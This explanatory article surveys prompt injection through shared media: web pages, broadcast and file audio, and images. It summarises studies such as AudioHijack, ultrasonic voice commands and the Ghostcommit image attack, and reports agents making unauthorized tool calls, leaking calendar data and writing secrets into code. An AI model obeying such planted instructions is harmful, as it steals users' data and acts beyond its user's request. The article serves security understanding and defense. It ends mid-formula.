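# Prompt injection through shared media: attacks in which one artifact reaches many AI agents

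## How one artifact can instruct many agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker places text, sound or an image where the model will take it in, and the model treats it as an instruction. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the early cases, the attacker was usually the person typing into the chat window. Developers have since connected models to search engines, mailboxes, browsers and payment systems, so models now read a lot of text from strangers. If thousands of these systems read the same page, a stranger who can write on it can reach all of them with one piece of text.

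### Agents and their context

An AI agent is a language model that reads material and uses tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or making payments. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps state between turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. A bare language model only takes one input and returns one output.

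The software around the model turns those single outputs into a working agent by running the model in a loop, which *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The model's context is everything it receives as input at one time. It starts with a system prompt, where the developer describes the tools and the rules the model should follow. The software adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. When the model calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

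After a few rounds, the context of an agent shopping for a frying pan may contain the developer's rules, the user's one-line request, a page of search results and the text of six web pages. Most of that text comes from people unknown to both the developer and the user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the agent's stored memories to this list.

### Orders and reading matter in one stream

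Older software can keep instructions and data apart. David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the typed-in value to the database separately, so that it cannot run the value, whatever it contains. Language models have no such separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It processes a sentence from the user in the same way as a sentence from a web page.

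Developers use special markers to label which parts of the context came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined what happens to those labels inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained small classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the trace left by the label itself. They then gave the model text that was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In one model, the classifiers gave this text a probability of about 88% of being the user's words and 9% of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was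 highest. In these tests, the label was one clue among several, and the text's style, which the attacker controls, outweighed it.

Even perfect labels would leave a difficulty, because much of what agents legitimately read, such as recipes, contains instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that messages from third parties, stored memories and the written procedures that agents load for a task all instruct by design. A defense that blocked all of these would also keep the agent from doing its work. The paper argues informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. David C reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective and expects that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is less definite.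 It lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable". These arguments don't establish how often models fail. Even if no rule is perfect, the failure rate could be one in two or one in a million, and only measurement can determine it.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the system. In an indirect injection, someone with no authority over the agent plants an instruction in material the agent will read. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's screening software for approval. The applicant has no access to the software, but the recruiter feeds the line into it along with the rest of the CV.

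Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They classified attacks by how the instruction arrives, what harm it does and whom it affects. They adapted the list of harms from existing work on computer security: theft of information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. To show that such attacks were feasible, they built mock applications on OpenAI's models that could search, read and send mail, consult an address book and keep notes. They also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's new search assistant. Planted text steered the models in both settings, and in most cases it continued to do so for the rest of the conversation. These were demonstrations on prepared material, and they reported no success rates. Instructions planted in code packages were much less effective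 on a code-completion tool when they were inside a larger program.

Choi and colleagues put the definition in symbols. Let I stand for the instructions of the developer and the user, T for data the agent can rely on, such as the sender's address that a mail service supplies, and U for data that outsiders can write, such as the body of the message. The attacker adds a passage A to U. The injection succeeds when

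LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U)),

that is, when the model produces almost the same output as it would if A had stood among the instructions from the start.

### One reader, many readers, and injections that spread

Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive from active delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the instruction in a public place and waits for a search to fetch it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it to a target, for example by emailing a chosen mailbox. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an attack may target particular people or large numbers of people.

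In a broadcast injection, the attacker puts one artifact (a web page, sound, image or document that carries the instruction) into a shared medium, meaning a source that many agents read, such as a search index, social feed, broadcast or code repository. The attacker doesn't need an address or a new message for each victim, as they would when attacking recipients individually. "Broadcast injection" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and such cases are mostly called indirect prompt injection, however many agents read the artifact. The nearest published category is the "systemic trap" in *AI Agent Traps*, a taxonomy by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A systemic trap is an input planted in a shared environment to trigger a failure across many agents together. It relies on the tendency of agents with the same base model or similar training data to respond alike.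 The taxonomy treats this class as more theoretical than attacks on single agents.

A self-spreading injection makes the agent that reads it copy the injection into new material, which other agents then read. Greshake and colleagues' mock mail assistant, for example, forwarded the injected message to people in the address book. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "prompt infection" for injections that arise inside a group of agents, for example through another agent.

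What a clean-up can achieve depends on the form of the attack. Deleting the page ends a broadcast injection, except for copies in caches and agents' memories. If the injection spreads itself, all the messages that descend from the first one stay in circulation after the first is deleted. Some cases fall in between. According to *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a malicious page can affect agents that never opened it, if they work from a summary or data that another agent extracted from it. In such cases, the harm reaches agents that never received the instruction itself.

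### Five steps from publication to action

Every indirect injection has to pass five steps, whether it reaches one agent or many. Someone publishes the artifact, an agent selects it, software converts it into model input, the model follows the instructions in it, and the agent has the permissions to carry them out. A failure at any step ends the attack for that agent.

In a harmless hypothetical case, a recipe site posts a page on searing steak, with a sentence asking AI assistants to recommend a particular brand of pan. Over a month, thousands of people ask their shopping agents for a good frying pan.

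A moderator, upload filter or code reviewer can catch an instruction that a stranger tries to post on someone else's platform, but the recipe site's owners wrote the instruction themselves and can publish it on their own page without any such review. Site owners are the usual source of planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found about 12,000 planted instructions among 1.2 billion URLs in a public web archive, and the site's own operator had added roughly four out of five of them.

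Next, the page has to appear in the agent's search results. An agent shopping for a blender never opens it, and an agent shopping for a pan opens it only if the search engine ranks it well, so Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to turn to search-engine optimisation. The search company can demote or delist the page. A developer can confine the agent to a list of approved shops, though this narrows its search. A shared medium also multiplies the page's readers at this step, because one ranking serves all the agents that send similar queries, and when one of them finds the page, many others do too.

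Software fetches a web page and passes it to the model in some page representation: plain text, full markup, the raw server response or a rendered snapshot. The sentence about pans reaches the model only if the software keeps the part of the page that contains it. A snapshot of the visible page omits comments in the page's code, and a program that extracts only ingredients and cooking times omits nearly everything else. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, so an agent working from snapshots would not receive them.

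A model that receives the planted sentence may follow it, ignore it or report it to the user. The obedience rate is the share of readings in which the model does what the planted instruction says, and both training and clear labelling can lower it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Obedience peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the representation preserved the structure of the page. Conversion therefore affects both whether the instruction reaches the model and how clearly it looks like part of a page. Even without an enforced boundary, the models ignored most of the instructions they read. These figures are a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed, because the task was to summarise a page and the instructions on the live web are mostly crude, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them.

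Finally, the agent must be able to do what the instruction asks. *Agents of Chaos* lists tool calls, file access, code execution and messages to other agents among the possible effects, and each requires a tool the developer chose to supply. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's recipe would then have no access to the user's payment card.

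That rule would stop the agent from buying the pan unasked, as would a spending limit or a request for confirmation. It would not stop the agent from recommending the pan, because recommending products is a shopping agent's job and takes no special permission. Every user whose agent read the page and complied gets an ordinary-looking answer with no sign of where it came from. Among the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real web pages, 1,040 promoted some content or product, and these came from only 35 hosts.

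### Planted falsehoods

Suppose instead that the recipe page gives no orders but falsely states that a safety agency has recalled the rival brand. An agent may recommend the same pan without obeying anyone, for a reason that would be good if the statement were true. Training a model to disregard every order in a web page would not prevent this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more general point that bad data can corrupt what an agent does, for instance through the values it passes to a tool, even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

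Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether they include false information. Choi and colleagues count a falsehood as indirect prompt injection if the model mistakes it for reliable data, such as a false name for a comment's author. The agent then continues the user's task using the attacker's false information, without treating it as an instruction.

Claims of authority are the hardest to judge. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If that is true, an agent that ignores the email fails its user. To measure the effect of such claims, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. The clause either asserted that the assistant already had authority to act or was neutral, sometimes remarking that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked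 only for a read-only task, such as a summary. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it. The false claim added only about four percentage points, so most of the failures came from the model's tendency to exceed its instructions with hardly any prompting.

An artifact in a shared medium can also influence many agents through false information rather than instructions. Franklin and colleagues describe a crowd of similar agents that all see the same sign that a stock is cheap and high-quality, and rush to buy it together. A forged sign would have the same effect without instructing any agent to buy.

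## Voice commands carried by broadcasts and recordings

Sound could carry one instruction to many machines years before language models had tools. In the early cases, the instruction was plainly audible. Someone on television spoke a wake word, the phrase that makes a voice assistant treat the next words as a request, and devices in viewers' homes responded. According to BBC News' *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, a 2014 Xbox advertisement turned on many of the consoles when the actor Aaron Paul spoke their start command.

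### Two broadcasts in 2017

On 5 January 2017, the San Diego station XETV covered a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Amazon Echo, an Alexa speaker. The anchor Jim Patton then spoke the order on air as if quoting the girl, including the wake word. Viewers complained that their devices had tried to buy dollhouses, according to ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017).

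Nobody knows how many devices reacted. Hackett (2017) reported in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* that the station spoke of "a handful" of attempted purchases and that Patton thought none had gone through. Little evidence supports later accounts of a wave of orders. The fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none. When its staff tried to order things through Alexa, the device always gave a price and waited for a spoken yes. Amazon told Snopes that every voice purchase needs this confirmation. It also told the trade magazine Adweek that the original story about the girl was most probably false, although BBC News reported that both items reached her home the next morning. Most likely, the broadcast woke some devices and the request for confirmation stopped the purchases.

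In April 2017, Burger King deliberately set off Google Home speakers with a 15-second commercial. *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017) describes the speakers as the commercial's intended audience. An actor spoke Google's wake phrase and asked what the Whopper burger was, and speakers in viewers' homes read out the start of the Wikipedia article on it. *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2017) describes what followed. After about three hours, the speakers still lit up when the commercial played but no longer answered it, though they did answer owners who asked the same question. Google made no comment, but the pattern suggests that it had blocked the recording and not the question. That same evening, Burger King broadcast altered versions during two late-night shows and announced that these "100% triggered"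 the speakers, though no independent count exists. Amazon has since built a defense that matches identical audio arriving at many devices.

Wikipedia users meanwhile rewrote the article's first line, adding that the burger caused cancer and contained cyanide. The speakers took their answer from this page, which anyone could edit, so Burger King could not control how they answered its question.

### Why software can pick up a command that people miss

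People in the room could hear both broadcasts, and an owner who hears an unwanted command can cancel it. Security researchers were already asking whether a device might act on a command that its owner did not notice or could not understand. They found three ways to make this happen, each using a different part of the process that turns sound into text.

Speech recognizers of that period cut sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds, reduced each frame to a few numbers describing its dominant frequencies, and matched those numbers to speech sounds. The reduction discards much of what people use to follow a voice, so a recording can sound like noise to listeners and still contain the information the recognizer uses.

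Ultrasound, which lies above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing, exploits the microphone. A microphone's output should be proportional to the sound that reaches it, but real ones distort slightly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled this as

s_out = A·s_in + B·s_in²,

where s_in is the incoming sound, A is the ordinary amplification and B is the strength of the distortion. Squaring a mixture of frequencies produces new ones, including the differences between the originals. Two frequencies that are both too high to hear can differ by an amount that falls in the range of speech. The microphone then creates a speech-like signal that nobody in the room could have heard, and the filter that should remove ultrasound comes too late in the circuit to catch it.

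The remaining way is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a sound or image that people hardly notice but that alters how a model interprets it. The sound added to a song doesn't have to contain the command by itself. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that the recognizer detected the command in the combined audio but not in the added sound alone.

### Garbled speech, ultrasound and songs, 2016 to 2018

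Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, called voice a "broadcast channel" and imagined attacks through a loudspeaker at an event or a popular online video. In their experiments, they played three garbled commands in a conference room with recorded background noise, about three metres from a Samsung phone and an iPhone that both used Google's speech recognition. The phones recognized 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of normal ones, but none of either beyond 3.5 metres.

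To find out what people understood, the researchers paid online workers to transcribe the recordings, with a bonus for correct answers and no limit on replays. The workers understood 41% of the garbled commands and 81% of the normal ones, but results varied widely between commands. The phones recognized the garbled wake phrase 95% of the time, while the workers got its meaning in 22% of their transcriptions. Garbling failed to conceal a command to call the emergency number, which the workers transcribed correctly 94% of the time.

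Carlini and colleagues then attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer whose inner workings they knew completely. In a quiet room, from half a metre away, Sphinx recognized one garbled command in 82 of 100 plays. One of 377 human transcriptions of such commands had the right meaning. However, the researchers had fitted that sound to one particular loudspeaker, while a broadcast plays through millions of different ones. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, University of Florida researchers later identified this dependence on specific speakers and microphones as a common weakness of hidden commands and tried to remove it.

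Zhang and colleagues used ultrasound to deliver voice commands to seven speech systems, including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa, on 16 device models. They started a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. Each attack they listed worked on at least one of the speech systems, but this does not show a high success rate on all of them. The attacker has to get close to the target device, for example by hiding a remote-controlled loudspeaker near the victim's desk or carrying one past. In a separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), ultrasound worked on an Android phone from more than three metres away and on an Amazon Echo from more than two.

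Ultrasonic voice commands put people near an attacker at risk, but not a station's whole audience, because ultrasound is badly suited to broadcasting. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, notes that these attacks need special ultrasonic transducers, which living-room televisions lack. Digital audio at the usual sampling rate of 44.1 kHz also cannot represent frequencies above about 22 kHz.

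Yuan and colleagues chose songs because people play them everywhere. They hid 12 commands in 26 songs, producing more than 200 altered recordings, and tested them on Kaldi, an open-source recognizer. When they supplied the recordings as files, Kaldi correctly recognized every word of every command. They then played two of the commands through three kinds of loudspeaker in a meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the result to Kaldi. Kaldi correctly recognized 60% to 96% of the words, depending on the loudspeaker and the command, but the share of complete commands it recognized may have been lower.

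None of 204 listeners could make out a command in either version. About 65% reported something abnormal in the recordings meant for loudspeakers, but most of those who heard noise attributed it to the speaker or the radio, and only about 2% attributed it to the song.

This was the only one of the three projects to try something like a broadcast. Yuan and colleagues put one command into a video of the kind YouTube accepts and played it through a desktop loudspeaker. A dictation app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose code they had never seen, transcribed the command from up to half a metre away. They also transmitted it on an FM frequency to an ordinary radio, and the app on three different phones recognized it every time. The app only displayed the words and did not act on them. It recognized two of three commands perfectly and the third not at all, and the open-source recognizer DeepSpeech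 got none of the altered songs right.

### Models that take in sound directly

Voice assistants in 2017 transcribed sound and compared the text with a fixed list of commands. An attacker was limited to those commands, and most devices had to detect a wake word first. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the design that has replaced this one in many voice products. A large audio-language model converts sound into tokens or numerical features and places them in its context next to the text, without first producing a transcript that someone could inspect. The same audio stream may hold both the user's spoken request and a recording that the user wants summarized, so audio, like text, now lacks a boundary between instructions and data.

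Some of these models can also call tools, so a planted instruction can make them search, download or send mail, and use the result of one call in the next. The attacker's audio can now reach an agent without a wake word or loudspeaker, because users supply it themselves when they ask the agent to transcribe a meeting, identify a song or summarize an online video. Chen and colleagues also point to agents that fetch media from web pages and messages by themselves. A popular podcast would be a shared medium because thousands of people would give the same file to their agents.

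Someone who broadcasts such a file can't know what each of those people will ask. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that altered sounds could plant instructions in two multimodal models, but people could hear the changes. Chen and colleagues set out to make altered recordings that sound natural and work whatever the user asks. They named the result AudioHijack.

The tests covered 13 models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and Google's Gemma 3n. The attacker's goals were to make the model ignore the audio, refuse the request, state falsehoods, pass on a phishing link or adopt a different persona. Each model was tested with ten target responses on 100 user requests not used to prepare the audio, for a total of 13,000 trials. The attack's average success rate was between 84% and 94%, depending on the goal. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to steer, with rates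 of 15% to 42%.

Three of the models could use tools, and their average rates of unauthorized tool calls ranged from 79% to 96%. The hardest task required the model to read the user's calendar and then email the contents to the attacker. Mistral's Voxtral Mini completed it in only 59% of trials, mostly because it often asked the user before sending the email. As with the dollhouses, a request for confirmation prevented the harm after the system had accepted the instruction.

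Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. All three made unauthorized tool calls. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal did so in 58% of trials, Voxtral Mini in 65% and the larger Voxtral Small in 41%. For each goal, the researchers had picked 50 trials that had already succeeded on a model running on their own machines, so recordings not selected this way would succeed less often. They reported the weaknesses to both companies and supplied examples.

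To prepare the audio, an attacker needs a model's internal parameters. The researchers could do this because Microsoft and Mistral publish close relatives of the agents they host. Voxtral Small shares only its audio encoder with the model used to attack it, and the phishing-link attack succeeded against it in just 14% of trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still transfers poorly between model families. A single altered podcast would therefore be most dangerous to listeners whose agents derive from the same published model, and might not affect other listeners' agents at all.

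Longer recordings were also harder to attack. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of audio, success on Gemma 3n fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute one. Altering a longer passage recovered most of the loss.

Chen and colleagues base the word "imperceptible" in their title on computed scores, which showed that the altered audio closely resembled a reference. That reference was a processed version of the original recording, not the original itself. They did not test the audio on human listeners, so whether a podcast audience would notice anything is still unknown.

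### Instructions laid over the user's own speech

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) returned to attacks that use sound in the room. The attacker plays an instruction while the user is talking to an agent, so the microphone records both. The researchers made 2,160 attack recordings covering eight everyday situations and ten ways of hiding the instruction. Some used frequencies at or beyond the edge of hearing, some distorted speech until it resembled noise, and some left the voice audible but used a foreign language, a dialect or unusual speed.

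They ran these against 11 models in a simulated environment that logged tool calls without carrying them out, with another language model helping to judge the outcomes. On average the models followed the planted instruction in 49% of trials. The kind of sound made more difference than the choice of model:

| Kind of sound | Average success over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 82% |
| Pulsed speech | 76% |
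| Foreign language | 72% |
| High frequency | 71% |
| Dialect | 56% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% |
| Changed speed | 42% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% |
| Inverted spectrum | 8% |
| Whisper | 6% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible model, following the planted instruction in 69% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least, at 27%. Flash-Lite's low rate is poor evidence of safety, because even without an attack it completed only 42% of users' requests, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that often fails to carry out its user's instructions will often fail to carry out an attacker's too. Liu and colleagues infer that better perception makes models more vulnerable, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an exception in their results. It completed slightly more ordinary requests than Gemini 3 Pro but followed the planted instruction in only 45% of trials.

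The attacks also cut the models' completion rate for users' own requests from 76% to 25%. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has at least a hint that something went wrong, although a busy user may take it for an ordinary mistake.

In a listener test, 20 volunteers from the laboratory spoke to a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial Chinese device with a built-in agent, without knowing when an attack would come or what form it would take. They made 600 judgments in total. The volunteers rarely noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time, but they often noticed distorted noise. When the attack used dialect or foreign speech, they heard a voice but mostly didn't understand the command. This last form of concealment depends on the audience, since someone among a million viewers will know a language that is foreign to 20 people in one laboratory.

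In a demonstration on the same phone, a barely perceptible command made the agent share the user's location and text the link to the attacker. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, among others, but do not claim that any company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

### Loudspeakers, rooms, compression and distance

An instruction broadcast to smart speakers has to survive compression by the broadcaster or website, the loudspeaker in each home, the echoes and noise of the room, and the distance to the microphone. The experiments test some of these conditions more thoroughly than others.

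| Source | Loudspeaker and room | Distance | Broadcast channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, 2017 | Viewers' own homes | Unknown | Television | Audible speech woke some devices |
| Carlini and colleagues | Conference room with noise | About 3 m | None | 60% of garbled commands |
| *Inaudible Voice Commands* | Special ultrasonic source | Over 3 m for a phone, over 2 m for an Echo | None | High success, by its own account |
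| Yuan and colleagues | Meeting room | 1.5 m | None | 60–96% of words |
| Yuan and colleagues | Desktop loudspeaker | Up to 0.5 m | Online video format | One command recognized |
| Yuan and colleagues | Radio receiver | Not stated | Simulated FM station | One command recognized every time |
| Chen and colleagues | None; files sent to the models | None | None | 41–65% for tool calls on commercial agents |
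| Liu and colleagues | Physical test setup | 2–5 m | None | 10 of 12 foreign-language attempts |

Only plain, audible speech has met all four conditions in real homes. Among the hidden commands, the altered songs came closest, but only with one or two commands, at short range, on recognizers from 2018. Liu and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how these attacks perform in rooms. Success generally fell with distance and angle. At half a metre, the average success rate dropped from 69% when the source faced the phone to 28% when it was at a right angle. Speech in a foreign language worked from the greatest distance. The 12 attempts in the table are single trials on three models, too few to estimate a success rate.

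A broadcaster also cannot time the planted words to arrive while every agent is listening, because viewers talk to their devices at different moments. Liu and colleagues found that success did not depend on precise timing, as long as the planted words overlapped with the user's. Even so, a commercial would reach only the agents in use when it aired, unless it also woke idle ones.

When users give recordings to their agents as files, three of the four conditions no longer apply, because no loudspeaker, room or distance separates the attacker's audio from the model. Only the hosting site's compression remains. Chen and colleagues tried to detect attacks by resampling, filtering and similarly processing their recordings, and they suspect that this failed because the attacker's alterations survived. If so, ordinary compression may not remove the alterations either, though they did not test this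 by uploading the recordings to a hosting site and downloading them again. Podcasts and videos processed as files are therefore a more plausible channel for hidden instructions than television sound played across a living room, although nobody has yet tested the whole route.

### Defenses that examine the sound

Ultrasound is the easiest of these signals to exclude, because no legitimate command needs it. A microphone that suppresses it before the distortion occurs solves the problem in hardware, and Yuan and colleagues mention the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. Zhang and colleagues showed that a trained classifier could tell recovered ultrasonic commands from ordinary speech. EarArray, a detector described in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. None of these measures works against an altered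 song, because it contains only audible frequencies.

Yuan and colleagues tested a way to detect songs that carry commands. The check transcribes the sound, disturbs it slightly, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if the texts differ. Adding noise exposed the songs meant for direct input as files but not those meant for loudspeakers. Lowering the sampling rate cut the attack's success rate to 0% for the files and 8% for the loudspeaker songs. These tests were preliminary and did not use songs made by an attacker who knew about the check. Carlini and colleagues reported a detector that identified their garbled commands with 99.8% accuracy, but that figure applies only to their own attacks.

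Speaker recognition checks whose voice is giving a command. In 2017, Siri accepted its wake phrase only from the person who had trained it, while the Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone, so a news anchor on air could wake it. Zhang and colleagues note that once a device is awake, it typically takes commands from any voice. A check on the wake phrase alone would therefore have missed an instruction played over the owner's own request. Liu and colleagues add that many devices serve guests and several family members, whose voices the owner has never registered, and that attackers can imitate voices.

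Their alternative needs no registered voices. Software separates the recording into a main voice and the sound beneath it, compares the two speakers, and blocks the input if the second differs from the first and is saying something meaningful. This reduced the attacks' average success rate from 49% to 14% across the ten kinds tested. The system raised false alarms on at most 1% of legitimate requests in recordings of street traffic and buses, but on 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, where other people were talking. Liu and colleagues expect it to be less reliable against a clone or replay of the user's own voice. It also has little to detect in altered music, where the instruction is not a second voice.

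A liveness check tests whether a sound comes from a person who is present or from a loudspeaker. It suits the 2017 incidents, since television sound comes from a loudspeaker, but it is useless when a user asks an agent to summarize a recording, because no recording is live. Carlini and colleagues considered a related measure, in which the user must answer a spoken challenge from the device, as well as simple alerts such as a beep after each command. An alert helps only if the owner is nearby and can still undo the action.

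When the sound reaches the model as a file, detection has to happen inside the model or around it. Chen and colleagues tried several methods against AudioHijack:

- Adding examples of attacks to the model's instructions lowered success by less than seven percentage points for most goals.
- Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings. It almost never caught attacks that merely made the model unhelpful.
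- Hiding parts of the audio and measuring how much the output changed gave scores of 0.71 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The best detector measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request, because altered audio drew an unusual share of it. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The 98% figure depends on how common attacks are in the test, and they would be so rare among ordinary podcasts that false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector. The detector then caught 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

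## Instructions carried by images

Thousands of people can give the same picture to their agents, just as they can with a podcast. Many agents also collect pictures that nobody asked them to look at. An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot before each step, so it receives the wallpaper, advertisements and social-media posts on the screen as well as the button it needs. The screenshot leaves out the parts of web pages that aren't displayed, where Khodayari and colleagues found most planted instructions, but it includes anything an attacker can make appear on the screen.

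An image can carry an instruction as words that the model reads, as words that appear only after software resizes or converts the file, or as a pattern of small changes that contains no words.

### How a model takes in a picture

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue. People see the light that a screen produces from those numbers, and they can't tell apart two colors that differ by a step or two. A vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images, works on the numbers themselves. Its image encoder turns them into numerical features of the kind the model uses for words. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe the result in a formula, which in simplified notation is

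output = D(T(question) ‖ V(image)),

where T converts the text, V is the image encoder, ‖ joins the two results end to end and D is the part of the model that writes the answer. The user's question and the stranger's picture enter D as one sequence, so images have the same missing boundary as text and sound.

An image can give a model instructions that people cannot see. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports on InkJect, a demonstration published by DeepKeep. A picture that looked blank to people carried an instruction that could make a model create an extra administrator.

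### Legible text and the PNG of July 2026

Developers train models to read signs, labels and scanned pages because users want this, and a model that can read a street sign can also read instructions written in an image. This ability was unreliable in 2023, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote an instruction on a picture and neither of the two models they tested followed it. Today's agents read text in images well enough for the method to work. The attacker relies on people overlooking the words, either because they are faint or because nobody opens the file. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison describes findings about faint text from the security team at Brave, a browser company, which examined Perplexity's Comet and other browsers with built-in agents. Brave warns that users who are signed in to a bank or mailbox could lose money or private data just by asking such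 a browser to summarize a Reddit post.

The second kind made news in July 2026, when Sood (2026) reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that a harmless-looking image could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data. The story was based on Ghostcommit, research by the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. According to Hyrax (2026), Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga led the work, which was published on 11 July.

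Ghostcommit begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a software project. The pull request contains an image and a file of coding conventions, which coding agents read automatically when they start. The conventions file does not mention secrets and only refers agents to the image, which contains the instructions in readable text. Later, when a developer gives an agent a routine task, the agent opens the image, follows the instructions, reads the project's passwords and keys, and writes them into the code in disguised form. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers as saying that this gets past reviewers because "nobody looks at images."

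Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model wrote the secrets into the source code when it ran inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. Inside Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the same convention but refused to follow it, calling the theft of secrets inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. They concluded that the software around the model mattered more than the model, because that software determines which files the agent loads, which conventions it trusts and whether it acts on text in a picture.

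Ghostcommit, a proof of concept, showed that two commercial tools could leak secrets this way, but Malwarebytes doesn't report how often the attack succeeded. Anyone who opened the image could have read the text, and a careful reviewer might have questioned the conventions file that the attack also needed. If a project accepts the change, though, the image becomes part of the project's files, and every developer's agent that works on them can encounter it.

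### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

Processing large images takes a lot of computation, so products often shrink them before passing them to a model. Shrinking replaces each group of pixels with a single pixel calculated from them. This removes some detail, but it can also make a pattern prominent that was too faint or scattered to notice at full size. An attacker can use this to hide a written instruction that appears only when the image is shrunk. The user sees an ordinary picture, but the model receives the version containing the instruction.

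Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) shows that this works on finished products. The security firm used such an image to extract user data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The firm also lists Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the agent product Genspark among the affected systems. According to SecurityWeek, in some cases, particularly with command-line tools, the victim does not see the shrunken image before the model processes it.

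The model correctly reads words that are in the picture it receives, and a user who saw that picture could read them too. The fault lies in the software, which displays one image to the user and submits another to the model. Showing users the submitted image would reveal the words to those who look, but it would not help when an agent fetches pictures while its user is away.

### Perturbations without words

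An adversarial perturbation leaves nothing to read at any size. If f is a model and x an image for which it gives the normal answer y, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x) = y but f(x + δ) = y*,

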